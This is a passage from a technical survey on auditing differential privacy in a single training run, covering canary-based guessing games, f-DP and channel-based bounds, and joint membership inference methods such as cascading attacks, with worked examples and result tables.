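The auditor chooses m canaries and tosses a fair coin for each. Canaries whose coins land heads go into the training data, together with ordinary records that the auditor always includes so that the model is still useful. After training, the auditor gives every canary a score that should be higher for members, such as how far the model's loss on that canary fell during training. The auditor guesses "member" for the highest scores and "non-member" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest. If δ is zero, the bound on ε depends only on the number of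 guesses, r, and how many were right.

Abstaining helps because most canaries affect the model only slightly. If the auditor plants 1,000 canaries, guesses about all of them and is right 600 times, the result supports an ε of about 0.3. If 90 of the 100 most confident guesses were right, those 100 guesses alone would support an ε of about 1.6.

The coin tosses ensure that the guesses measure leakage. They alone decide which canaries are members, so someone who never saw the model would be right about half the time. If the non-members were newer photographs, for example, a guesser could pick them out without the model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) identifies the random inclusion of canaries as the key assumption behind audits with one run and with many.

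### Why the number of correct guesses is limited

This argument assumes that δ is zero and that training has produced a particular model, which fixes the guesses. Before training, the first canary was equally likely to be in or out of the training data. With the other coin tosses held fixed, the training algorithm is at most e^ε times as likely to produce this model with the canary as without it, and vice versa. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a guess about this canary is right are at most e^ε to 1, so the probability is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This bound is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 98.2% at ε = 4.

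Now suppose somebody reveals the first coin toss, and turn to the second canary. Its odds were also even before training, because the tosses are independent. The limit from DP also still applies, because it holds whatever the other records are. So the second guess has the same maximum probability of being right, whether or not the first guess was right. Repeating the argument for all r guesses gives

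Pr[at least v correct guesses] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v],

where the binomial variable counts the heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). The bound is exact for randomised response, a survey technique that reports each yes-or-no answer truthfully with that probability and otherwise reverses it.

This is why one run can replace many. The guesses all depend on the same model's noise, but the coin tosses are independent, which is enough for the bound to hold. Applying group privacy to 100 canaries would have given a much weaker bound, since the guarantee for changing all 100 at once is only 100ε.

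In the example above, 90 of 100 guesses were right. This accuracy alone gives an ε of ln(90/10), or 2.2, but some of the correct guesses may have been luck. If the true ε were 1.6, each guess would be right at most 83% of the time, and the probability of 90 or more correct guesses would be at most 4%. At ε = 1.7, that probability could be as high as 8%. The auditor can therefore reject values of ε up to about 1.6 at 95% confidence, so the empirical epsilon is about 1.6. As with repeated training, the number of guesses limits how large the empirical epsilon can be. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would support an ε of only 3.5.

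### The first results on CIFAR-10

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a Wide ResNet, giving the auditor access to every training step. They used 5,000 canaries, each a gradient of maximum length in a single coordinate, as in the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, and gave every canary a different coordinate. At each step, the auditor measured how far the update pointed along each canary's gradient, then summed these measurements over the run. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 78% without the audit to 76%, at a stated budget of 8.

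For stated budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the empirical epsilons were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. Nasr and colleagues had come much closer to a budget of 8, but they measured each step separately and assumed a shape for the noise. The one-run method needs no such assumption. Its scores cover the whole run, so they reflect mistakes in how the code draws its batches. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge reduces the confidence below the stated 95%.

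Adding canaries raised the bound by smaller and smaller amounts, and adding ordinary training records had no effect. The attack was already close to the worst case that the proof for DP-SGD allows, which suggests that much of the remaining gap came from the step that turns guesses into a bound.

### Why Gaussian noise makes the bound loose

To check this, Steinke and colleagues replaced the neural network with simple algorithms whose ε they could calculate. With randomised response at ε = 4 and 10,000 guesses, the audit gave 3.87. They then gave each of 100,000 canaries its own signal with Gaussian noise, at a separation of 1. The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the best bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. More guesses would have been less accurate on average, and fewer would have increased the statistical uncertainty.

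δ complicates auditing with one run, because an algorithm can satisfy (ε, δ)-DP and still concentrate all the failures that δ allows in a few bad runs. Steinke and colleagues construct an algorithm that, in 5% of runs, reveals extra information about exactly the canaries on which the auditor will guess. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for having seen one of the bad runs. With 100,000 canaries and 1,510 guesses, failures could then account for about 1.3% of the guesses, even though δ is only 0.001%. That is large compared with the attacker's error rate, which is below 5%.

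Gaussian noise doesn't behave like this, but a single pair of ε and δ can't express the difference. Another formulation, f-DP, describes an algorithm by a curve that gives the smallest share of members an attacker can miss at each FPR. At a separation of 1, the best accuracy without abstaining is 69%, which by itself supports an ε of only 0.8, even with unlimited guesses. If the auditor assumes the curve for Gaussian noise, the same accuracy implies a separation of 1 and an ε of 4.4.

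Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024) built a one-run audit on this idea in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, and they also changed the guessing game. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. The auditor arranges the canaries in sets of K, trains on one randomly chosen member of each set, and then guesses which one it was or abstains. With sets of two, this is the same as splitting the canaries at random into equal halves. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, at a stated privacy budget of 8 and with every step visible, this audit gave 4.7 and the original one-run audit gave 3.3.

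The improvement requires an added assumption. Rejecting the Gaussian curve for a separation of 1 shows that the algorithm leaks more than that curve allows at some point, but not necessarily at the δ the auditor wants to report. To convert the result into an ε at that δ, the auditor must assume that the algorithm's true curve also belongs to the Gaussian family.

### An audit as bits through a noisy channel

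Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, treat the audit as a communication problem to explain why these bounds are loose and what a good one-run audit requires. Each coin toss is one bit of a message. The encoder includes a canary in the training data or leaves it out, depending on the bit. The training algorithm is the channel, and its noise corrupts the message. The decoder is the membership inference attack, which tries to recover each bit from the output.

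A private algorithm is a channel too noisy for reliable communication. Mutual information measures how much gets through. It is 1 when the decoder always recovers a fair random bit and 0 when the recovered bit reveals nothing about the original. At a separation of 1, even the best decoder gets at least 31% of the bits wrong, and each recovered bit carries at most about 0.11 bits of information. An auditor can work backward from this limit by counting the errors, adding a margin for chance, finding the f-DP curve whose lowest possible error rate matches the result, and reading off the ε at the chosen δ.

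In tests on a plain Gaussian mechanism, this procedure came close to the exact ε, while the original one-run audit stayed well below it. For randomised response and for Laplace noise, another standard way to make an answer private, it needed about a tenth as many canaries as the original audit to reach the same bound. It also gave higher bounds on DP-SGD, especially with 1,000 canaries, but a gap remained even with 10,000.

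Xiang and colleagues also audited a flawed variant of DP-SGD that divides each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. The division is meant to reduce each record's influence, but a large gradient can still have the full length C after clipping, so the noise is far too small. Their audit exposed the error at every budget they tested, while the original method did so only when the claimed budget was small.

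The procedure works best when the auditor can recover each bit independently of the others. Suppose two canaries would each raise the same coordinate by one unit if included, and the coordinate has risen by about one unit. The auditor can tell that one of the canaries was probably in the training data, but not which. Xiang and colleagues call this interference. They prove that if the recovered value of a bit also depends on the other bits, no decoder can reach the lowest error rate that the algorithm's privacy guarantee allows. The errors may also be correlated, which makes their average a less reliable estimate.

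They conclude that auditing n canaries in one run requires at least n independent sources of noise, and that n must be large enough for the average to be stable. If an algorithm publishes a noisy sum with d coordinates and d is at least n, each canary can have its own coordinate. A neural network with millions of parameters has more than enough coordinates for 5,000 canaries. But a hospital that publishes one noisy count of its patients has only one source of noise, so an auditor would have to run the algorithm many times.

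### What one run cannot reveal

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) studied how close the best possible attacker could get to the true ε when δ is zero. An audit that repeats the training can always approach the true value, given the right pair of datasets, the right attack and enough runs. A one-run audit can fail badly even with unlimited canaries, as they show with three algorithms that give no privacy guarantee.

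One of the algorithms publishes a randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, but needs many guesses to report a high bound, so most of the guesses will be little better than chance. Another algorithm publishes all its data with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing, so an auditor who runs it once will usually find no problem. The last takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry exactly, but an auditor who has to guess entries that were all set by coin tosses can't do better than chance.

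This last example is a pure case of interference. DP protects each record against an attacker who may know all the others, but the one-run auditor must guess about each canary without knowing the rest. Keinan and colleagues prove that, as the auditor adds canaries, the bound approaches the true ε only if the number of canaries that the output exposes almost as badly as DP permits also grows without limit. A one-run audit is thus as valid as one based on independent runs, but its bound may be much looser. A reassuring result could reflect any of these three problems.

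Xiang and colleagues treat avoiding interference as a firm design rule, but their decoder has to guess every bit. An auditor that can abstain can do better by accepting some interference, because putting several canaries on each coordinate gives more chances that noise and batch selection will leave some of them badly exposed. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a stated budget of 2, and had the auditor make 100 guesses. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. With many more, it fell because of the added interference.

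Keinan and colleagues also propose an adaptive audit, in which the guesser learns the true answer after each guess. Once the guesser knows that one canary was in the training data, they can allow for its effect on the coordinate and judge the next canary more accurately. The proof still holds because its limit on each guess already applies to a guesser who knows the earlier coin tosses. In a simulation of a single training step, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept improving. They have not yet tested the adaptive audit by training a real model.

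Most one-run audits plant many records, called canaries, but score each one separately and combine the results only when counting correct guesses. They therefore don't use what one canary's membership implies about another's. Joint decoding uses this information by inferring several memberships together from the same output.

### Getting more from the same training run

The channel analysis by Xiang and colleagues assumes that errors on different canaries are independent. This does not hold in general for one-run audits, because the canaries share a model and the auditor picks the most confident guesses by comparing their scores. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), by Xiang and a partly different team, removes the assumption. It uses order statistics to calculate how the highest of many scores should be distributed, instead of treating them as a typical sample. This matters because the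 top 100 scores out of 10,000 will look impressive even when they contain little information.

With this change, they report tight results for several standard algorithms, including Gaussian noise added to randomly drawn batches, as in DP-SGD. Earlier one-run methods gave very weak bounds for that algorithm. Their bound also depends less on choosing a good number of guesses. It takes the guesses as given, so any improvement in the attack will further improve the bound.

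Turning each score into a guess still discards information, because a canary just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. Suppose training takes 2,500 steps, each batch contains 8.2% of the records, and the noise is 2.62 times the clipping threshold C. A canary in the training data enters about 205 batches and adds C to its coordinate each time, for a total of 205C. The total noise in that coordinate has a standard deviation of 131C. The scores of canaries in the training data are therefore centred about 1.56 standard deviations above the scores of those left out. Because each score is a sum of many small independent contributions, its distribution is very close to normal.

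The auditor fits one normal curve to the scores of the canaries that were in the training data and another to the scores of those left out. It then reports the lowest ε among all pairs of curves consistent with the data at 95% confidence. On CIFAR-10, with a stated budget of 8, it reported 6.7. With only 100 canaries, it gave a higher bound than the earlier audits did with almost 2,500.

A tighter lower bound on ε makes an audit better at finding bugs. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three bugs into training code with a claimed ε of 8. An audit detects a bug in this code only if its lower bound exceeds 8.

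| Error in the code | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Batches drawn at twice the planned rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The original audit missed all three errors, even though one of them nearly tripled the true ε.

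Like earlier audits that assumed a Gaussian shape, this one depends on tails that the auditor never observes, since it uses 5,000 scores to estimate events with a probability of one in 100,000. Agrawal and colleagues defend this by calculating that the approximation error is about a thousand times smaller than δ, and by showing that the scores of absent canaries match the predicted curve except in the extreme tails, where there are few data. But the calculation assumes that the code adds noise as designed. The three errors in the table move or stretch the curves without changing their shape. A bug that leaked a lot on rare occasions would change the shape, and the fitted curves could miss it.

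### Better scores when only the final model is visible

All these gains on DP-SGD came from auditors who could see every step and insert gradients. An auditor who can only add pictures to the training data and query the finished model has a much harder task. Steinke and colleagues found that this auditor needs enough canaries to be confident of the result, but not so many that the model can't memorise them all. Extra training data, which made no difference when every step was visible, greatly weakened this audit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the finished model leaks less or their attack was too weak.

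The attack ranked canaries only by the model's loss, so it misclassified easy images as members. Training hundreds of shadow models to correct this, as in LiRA, would defeat the purpose of a one-run audit.

Liu and colleagues instead train one additional network on pictures the audited model never saw. This network learns to predict, from a picture alone, the average and spread of the scores the audited model would give that picture if it were not a member. The auditor then ranks each canary by how high its actual score falls within the predicted distribution (its quantile), so the technique is a form of quantile regression.

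Their largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 20,000 pictures, all of them canaries. The average empirical epsilon rose from 0.09 to 0.25 with the bound from Mahloujifar and colleagues. With 5,000 canaries and 45,000 ordinary pictures, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.21 with the original bound and fell slightly with the Mahloujifar bound. Neither bound was consistently better in this setting, whereas the f-DP audit has a clear advantage when every step is visible.

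After the threefold increase, the bound is still small and well below the 1.6 that Nasr and colleagues measured by training 2,000 models. Liu and colleagues tried every multiple of ten as the number of guesses and kept the highest bound from each run. This tends to inflate the results both with and without their method, so comparing the two is more informative than either figure alone.

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require training any extra models. Instead of using shadow models, the attack queries the audited model on pictures that are similar to the canary but were not in the training data. If the model is much more confident about the canary than about these neighbours, the canary was probably a member. The rest of the calculation is the same as in the offline version of LiRA.

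The neighbours have to be similar to the canary, but not nearly identical. If the model has memorised a canary, it will also be unusually confident about a nearly identical neighbour, and the difference between the two disappears. Rita and colleagues find neighbours by searching the test set for the most similar pictures of the same class, or by having an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produce altered versions of the canary. They also try scoring the neighbours on a copy of the model saved early in training, before it has memorised much. An outside attacker would rarely have such a copy, but an auditor who controls the training can easily save one.

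They tested the attack on 500 mislabelled canaries, using three image datasets and models trained with DP-SGD, another defence, or no defence. Scoring with neighbours from the test set worked better than the original one-run scores in most cases. Generated neighbours worked better than those from the test set, and using the early copy improved the results with both. The attacks closed much of the gap to attacks that use shadow models.

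These comparisons are better evidence of the scores' potential than of what an auditor could certify. For the generated neighbours, Rita and colleagues reported the highest result from 36 combinations of settings, and they chose the early copy that revealed the most. To get a valid lower bound on ε, an auditor has to make both choices in advance or on a separate set of canaries.

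## Inferring the membership of several records together

The attacks described so far score each record separately. Joint decoding infers the membership of several records together. It helps most when the records affect the model in similar ways, because a single-record attack then easily attributes one record's effect to another.

### How the output links the memberships

Suppose two people each toss a coin to decide whether to give a charity £100, and the charity publishes the day's total. Before the total appears, knowing one person's choice doesn't help anyone guess the other's. If the total is £100, exactly one of them gave, so anyone who learns that the first person gave also learns that the second did not. The two choices are therefore no longer independent for someone who has seen the total.

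Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* that most attacks treat memberships as independent because the records were drawn independently, but that the memberships become dependent once the attacker sees the model's outputs. The trained model is a common effect of the memberships, which statisticians call a collider, and observing a collider makes its causes dependent.

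*White-box vs Black-box* (2019) gives a formula that helps to explain how training creates this dependence. The probability of a particular set of parameters is taken to be proportional to e^(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the members and T describes how random the training is. Although each member adds its own loss to L, an attacker can't judge the records one at a time, because the probabilities of all possible models must sum to one and the factor that ensures this depends on the whole training set. For example, if two photographs are nearly identical, training on either one lowers the loss on both. A low loss on the first is then weaker evidence of membership for an attacker who knows that the second was in the data.

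Researchers have also studied dependence that exists before training. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) considers training records that are related to one another, for example because they all come from one of several sources. Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, use dependence between a person's attributes, such as age and income, to infer from published averages whether that person was in the data. Joint decoding requires neither kind of dependence, so it works even if an auditor decides whether to include each record by tossing a separate fair coin.

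### Two records and one noisy sum

For example, an algorithm might add up the vectors of its records and publish the sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each coordinate. Record 1 contributes (1, 0) and record 2 contributes (0.8, 0.6). Each record is included or left out by a fair coin flip. Without noise, the sum would be (0, 0) with neither record, (1, 0) with record 1 alone, (0.8, 0.6) with record 2 alone and (1.8, 0.6) with both.

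A single-record attacker measures how far the output points along record 1's vector, which here is the first coordinate. Before the noise, that coordinate is 0 or 0.8 without record 1, and 1 or 1.8 with it, so the best threshold is 0.9. The values 0.8 and 1 are only a third of a standard deviation from the threshold, so the attacker is right 63% of the time in those cases. In the other two cases the attacker is almost always right, which brings the average accuracy to 81%.

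An attacker who doesn't know whether either record was in the data can do better by using both coordinates. Record 1 has no effect on the second coordinate, but record 2 raises it by 0.6, or two standard deviations. From that coordinate alone, the attacker can tell whether record 2 was in the data 84% of the time, and can then allow for its effect on the first. The best way to combine the coordinates is to calculate how likely the published output is under each of the four membership combinations, then compare the sum of the two likelihoods with record 1 in the data to the sum of the two without it. Numerical integration over all possible outputs gives an accuracy of 90%.

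An attacker who already knows whether record 2 was in the data can subtract its contribution exactly. Record 1 then moves the first coordinate by 3.33 standard deviations, and the attacker's accuracy is Φ(3.33/2), or 95%. In this example, joint decoding recovers about three-fifths of the accuracy that the single-record attacker loses by not knowing record 2's membership.

Joint inference can't recover all the information an attacker loses by not knowing the other record's membership, because some outputs are ambiguous. The output (0.9, 0.3) is halfway between the sums for record 1 alone and record 2 alone, and each explanation has a probability of 49%. The attacker is almost certain that exactly one of the records was in the data, but can't tell which. Learning that record 2 was in would lower the probability that record 1 was in from 50% to 1%, and learning that record 2 was out would raise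 it to 99%. By a standard identity in information theory, the information about record 1 that an attacker loses by not knowing record 2's membership equals the dependence between the two memberships that remains after seeing the output.

### Why joint decoding cannot pass the DP bound

Differential privacy already accounts for the attacker with 95% accuracy, because its guarantee holds even against someone who knows all the other records. Both vectors have length 1, so the release has a separation of 3.33, which allows a balanced accuracy of at most the same 95%. At a δ of 10⁻⁵, the corresponding ε is about 19, a very weak guarantee.

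Xiang and colleagues prove that an attacker who doesn't know the other records' memberships can't do better than one who does. For any fixed values of those memberships, the outputs with and without the target record are at least as hard to tell apart as the DP guarantee requires. An attacker who doesn't know the values sees a mixture of these cases, and mixing can't make the two distributions easier to tell apart. Joint decoding can therefore approach the DP bound but not exceed it.

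*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* objects that an attacker who knows every record but one is unrealistically strong. This is a fair objection to using the bound to predict what ordinary attackers will achieve. Joint decoding weakens it somewhat, because the attacker needs to know only what the candidate records contain and can infer part of the information about their membership from the model. The attacker in the example started with no information about record 2's membership and still got more than halfway from 81% to 95%.

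### The likeliest combination and the best guess for each record

A joint attack can look for the single most probable combination of memberships, or it can look for the most probable answer for each record. These can differ. Suppose the algorithm in the example publishes (0.55, 0.15). The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| Record 1 | Record 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In | Out | 42% |
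| Out | In | 34% |
| Out | Out | 24% |
| In | In | less than 0.1% |

The most probable combination has record 1 in the data. But the probability that record 1 was out is 34% plus 24%, or 58%, so the best guess about record 1 alone is "out". Record 2 was also more likely out than in. Guessing each record separately therefore gives "out" for both, which is less probable than either of the two combinations above it in the table.

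Engineers faced the same problem with radio channels shared by several transmitters. *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013) distinguishes the jointly optimum detector, which minimises the chance of any error in the whole message, from the individually optimum detector, which minimises the error rate for each bit. It treats both as versions of a single detector with an adjustable assumed noise level. Set to the true noise level, the detector gives the best guess for each bit. As the assumed noise shrinks towards zero, its output moves to the most probable message. An attacker who underestimates the noise can therefore end up inferring the most probable combination of records instead of making the best guess about each one. In the example, an attacker who assumes noise of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would put the probability that record 1 was included at 88%, when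 the correct figure is 42%.

The separate guesses usually matter more for measuring leakage, because TPR, FPR and the number of correct guesses in a one-run audit are all calculated by counting individual records. An auditor who wants to abstain on doubtful records also needs a probability for each one, which the most probable combination doesn't provide. In the example, the choice makes little difference to average accuracy, since using the most probable combination lowers accuracy on record 1 by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

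Both calculations become infeasible with many records, because each additional record doubles the number of combinations. *A Variational Inference Framework for Soft-In-Soft-Out Detection in Multiple Access Channels* (2008) describes both optimal detectors as requiring prohibitive computation and uses approximations instead. Membership attackers also have to approximate. In addition, attackers on a neural network have to train shadow models to estimate the likelihood of what they observe, which a radio engineer can write down directly for each received signal.

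Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, show how much an exact attack would need even for one target record. If the attacker knew all the other memberships, and the target was equally likely to be in or out, the probability that it was in would be

σ(−ℓ(θ) − ln A).

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), ℓ(θ) is the target model's loss on the record, and A is the average of e^(−loss) on the record over models trained with those other members. The attacker checks whether the target model fits the record better than such models usually do. Since the other memberships are unknown, even the best guess about one record requires considering them jointly. The attacker has to repeat the calculation for many possible combinations of memberships and average the results, giving more weight to combinations that are more plausible given the target model.

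Inferring several memberships together directly would require a separate set of shadow models for every target and every sampled combination of memberships. Lassila and colleagues instead train one set on random samples of the data and reuse it for all targets and combinations. Their attack, BASE, matches or beats LiRA and RMIA with much less computation, and they prove that it ranks records exactly as RMIA does at one setting of RMIA's margin. But because it shares the shadow models, BASE can't use what the attacker could learn from the other memberships.

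Lassila and colleagues keep part of it in a second attack, for neural networks that learn from graphs such as citation networks. In these models, a paper's presence changes the predictions for the papers it is linked to, so the attack uses the neighbours' losses as well as the target's. It samples possible memberships for the other papers, either at random or using a preliminary attack, and averages over them. The neighbours' losses helped most on the larger and harder datasets.

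### Cascading membership inference

Du and colleagues try to recover the lost information for ordinary classifiers. They start from Gibbs sampling, a standard way to explore a large set of combinations without listing them all. The attacker begins with an arbitrary guess for every record. The attacker then takes one record and calculates the probability that it was in the data, given the model's outputs and the current guesses about all the other records. The new guess for that record is drawn at random, with that probability of guessing that it was included. The attacker does the same for the next record, and goes through the whole list repeatedly. Du and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the frequency of each combination matches its true probability.

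This is accurate in principle but takes an impractical amount of computation, because each draw needs shadow models trained with the current guesses about the other records. If each draw took 256 shadow models, a single pass through 60,000 candidates would require more than 15 million, and many passes may be necessary. In the two-record example with the output (0.9, 0.3), a sampler whose current guess was "record 2 alone" would have about a 1% chance of changing it at each draw. It would typically need dozens of passes to reach "record 1 alone", which is just as probable.

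Cascading Membership Inference replaces this random search with a quick, greedy one. It uses an existing shadow-model attack, such as LiRA.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of the candidate records and scores every candidate with the existing attack.
2. The attacker picks one shadow model and attacks it as a rehearsal, since they know which records it was trained on. The highest score of any non-member in the rehearsal becomes the threshold for confident members. The tenth-lowest score of any member becomes the threshold for confident non-members.
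3. Candidates beyond either threshold on the real target become "anchors", whose memberships the attacker now treats as known.
4. The attacker trains a new set of shadow models. Every training set contains all the anchors judged to be members and none of those judged to be non-members, while chance still decides the rest.
5. The attacker scores all candidates again, adds new anchors, and repeats. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round adds fewer than 30 new anchors of each kind.
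6. The attacker computes the final scores from the shadow models of all rounds together.

The new shadow models help because they resemble the target model more closely. In ordinary LiRA, the other records vary at random between shadow models, which widens the curves that the attacker fits for "in" and "out". In the two-record example, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 when record 2's membership is unknown, but only 0.3 when it is known. Fixing the anchors removes part of this variation, so the attacker can detect a smaller signal from the target record.

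Du and colleagues describe the method as a shortcut to the most probable combination, but its final output is a separate score for each record, which they evaluate by TPR and FPR. The method therefore combines elements of both approaches without being optimal for either.

### What the cascade gained

They added the cascade to six attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, and tested them on four image datasets. They also tested it with LiRA on shopping records and Texas hospital records. In each case they trained the target model on a random half of a pool of records and gave the attacker the whole pool. The table shows the results for LiRA, without the cascade before each arrow and with it after. Running times are for a cluster of eight A100 GPUs.

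| Dataset | TPR at 0.001% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12% → 0.77% | 1.23% → 2.10% | 2.3 → 13.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.72% → 4.42% | 6.28% → 8.34% | 3.5 → 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.64% → 3.86% | 8.45% → 9.71% | 5.8 → 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.15% → 36.74% | 37.62% → 45.37% | 10.2 → 71.5 |
| Purchase | 1.26% → 2.08% | 11.33% → 15.64% | 1.0 → 5.1 |
| Texas | 10.28% → 17.34% | 24.24% → 27.38% | 1.2 → 5.9 |

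The most striking gain is on MNIST, where the TPR at the lowest FPR rose more than fivefold, but it is also the least certain. About 30,000 of the 60,000 pictures in the pool were non-members, so an FPR of 0.001% allows only 0.3 false alarms, which in practice means none. The TPRs before and after the gain correspond to about 36 and 231 members that scored higher than every non-member, and a single non-member with an unusually high score could change either count a lot. The results are averages over five runs, which reduces this sensitivity. They are for a ResNet50. The TPR on MNIST rose about sevenfold with a VGG16, but only from 0.23% to 0.36% with a DenseNet121.

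At an FPR of 0.1%, where the counts are larger, the improvements are smaller but consistent. Average accuracy barely changed (on MNIST it rose from 51.3% to 52.7%), so the cascade mostly helps the attacker identify a few more records with confidence.

The cascade also trains up to ten times as many shadow models as LiRA, but two results suggest that this alone does not explain the gain. LiRA stopped improving at about 256 shadow models, and a version of the cascade with only 64 per round did better than LiRA in the same computing time. The best evidence that the gain comes from inferring memberships together is an experiment in which Du and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST pictures into separate groups and let the cascade use only the dependence within each group. The TPR at 0.001% FPR fell from 0.77% with all the pictures together to 0.69% in groups of 10,000, 0.45% in groups of 1,000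 and 0.27% in groups of 100. With one picture at a time it was 0.12%, the same as for plain LiRA.

Most of the improvement comes early. One extra round on MNIST raised the TPR from 0.12% to 0.41%, so an attacker with limited compute can stop there. They can also choose the anchors with a simple attack based on the model's loss and use the more compute-intensive attack only for the final scores.

Du and colleagues also tried a version closer to true Gibbs sampling. It drew each record into the new training sets with probability proportional to its score, instead of fixing the anchors. With the same ten rounds, it reached 0.35% on MNIST and 29.5% on CIFAR-100, better than LiRA but worse than the greedy cascade. They attribute the shortfall to the small number of rounds, since Gibbs sampling needs many more to work well.

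### When an anchor is wrong

Unlike a Gibbs sampler, the cascade never revises an earlier guess, so a mistaken anchor stays in every later round and distorts the scores of the records that overlap with it. In the two-record example, if the output is (0.9, 0.3) and the attacker wrongly fixes record 2 as a member, they will conclude with 99% confidence that record 1 is not a member. Both answers are then wrong, and the high confidence in the second gives no sign of the error.

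Du and colleagues measured the effect by varying the threshold for non-members. When they relaxed it from the tenth-lowest member score in the rehearsal to the 25th-lowest, the number of anchors on MNIST rose from 1,310 to 2,437, but the TPR at 0.001% FPR fell from 0.77% to 0.43%. A stricter threshold, at the lowest member score, gave only 245 anchors and an even lower TPR of 0.22%. On CIFAR-100 the 15th-lowest score worked best, so the best threshold depends on the data. The attacker can't check which threshold is best for the real target, because its members are unknown.

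Oakley and colleagues found a similar danger in a different setting. In one of their examples, half of the attributes in a table repeat one another. An attacker who knows which half can ignore the repetition and do much better, but an attacker who picks the wrong half does worse than if they had never noticed any repetition.

The cascade also depends on how well the attack inside it works. One of the six attacks, which compares the target model's loss with the losses of shadow models trained without the record, had a TPR of zero on Fashion-MNIST at both FPRs, and its TPR remained at zero with the cascade. If some non-members have the highest scores, the attacker cannot reliably identify any members to start from.

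### What the attacker has to hold

An attacker using the cascade needs the candidate records before training the shadow models, because the anchors have to go into the training sets. In the experiments, the attacker held every training record, mixed with an equal number of non-members, and only had to separate the two. An auditor is in the same position by design, and so is a data broker who sold a company part of a customer list and wants to know which part the company used. Someone who holds only a neighbour's medical record gains nothing from the cascade, as the test with one picture at a time shows.

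Du and colleagues designed a second attack for attackers who can't train new shadow models after receiving the candidates. It judges each candidate separately, using the behaviour of similar records to estimate how the candidate would behave as a member. On CIFAR-100 it had a TPR of 5.9% at an FPR of 0.001%, compared with 2.7% for the best earlier attack under the same restriction.

The cascade attacker also needs to know roughly how the target was trained. On CIFAR-100, using a different network for the shadow models usually made little difference, but the attack performed noticeably worse when MobileNetV2 was involved. The published tests cover only classifiers, not models that generate text or images.

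### Results against DP-SGD

The cascade is easiest to use against models trained without privacy protection, because an attacker can identify some members almost with certainty. Du and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models trained using DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of 10 and different amounts of noise.

| Training | Stated ε | Model accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, with cascade |
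|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 90.1% | 8.45% | 9.71% |
| Clipping only | None | 81.9% | 1.36% | 2.80% |
| Noise multiplier 0.2 | Over 1,000 | 48.6% | 0.29% | 0.35% |
| Noise multiplier 0.5 | 31 | 36.5% | 0.21% | 0.29% |
| Noise multiplier 1.0 | 4 | 30.5% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

With clipping alone, the cascade doubled the TPR. When the trainer also added noise, the gain shrank to less than a tenth of a percentage point. Du and colleagues explain that the attacker can no longer find reliable anchors. The relative improvement at ε = 4 was still almost 30%, but with 25,000 members in the training set, that means identifying about 45 members instead of 35. The table doesn't show how much these counts varied between runs.

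The two-record example suggests why noise has this effect. If the noise in each coordinate is 1 instead of 0.3, the separation is 1 and the stated ε is about 4.4. The attacker who looks only at the first coordinate is right 67.8% of the time, and the one who knows record 2's membership is right 69.1%. Joint decoding can add at most 1.4 percentage points, because the privacy noise now hides more than the uncertainty about record 2 does. With thousands of overlapping records, the uncertainty about the others can be much larger than the noise, so joint decoding may help more, but each of those memberships is also harder to infer.

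At ε = 4, these private models were about half as accurate as the best private models are with a smaller budget. A well-trained private model uses its privacy budget more efficiently, and the cascade might work better or worse against it. Neither this experiment nor the large gains on undefended models show which.

### From joint guesses to a certified epsilon

No published audit appears to have used joint decoding of this kind to certify a larger ε. Du and colleagues report error rates but don't convert them into a lower bound on ε. The one-run audits by Steinke and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues all score each canary separately. The most similar audit is the adaptive one that Keinan and colleagues simulated. Its guesser also uses some memberships to infer others, but it works from confirmed answers, whereas the cascade has only its own guesses.

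The theorem by Steinke and colleagues allows the guesses to be any function of the training algorithm's output, so an auditor could replace the separate scores with a full cascade and use the same formula. The auditor would still have to meet several conditions that the published experiments did not.

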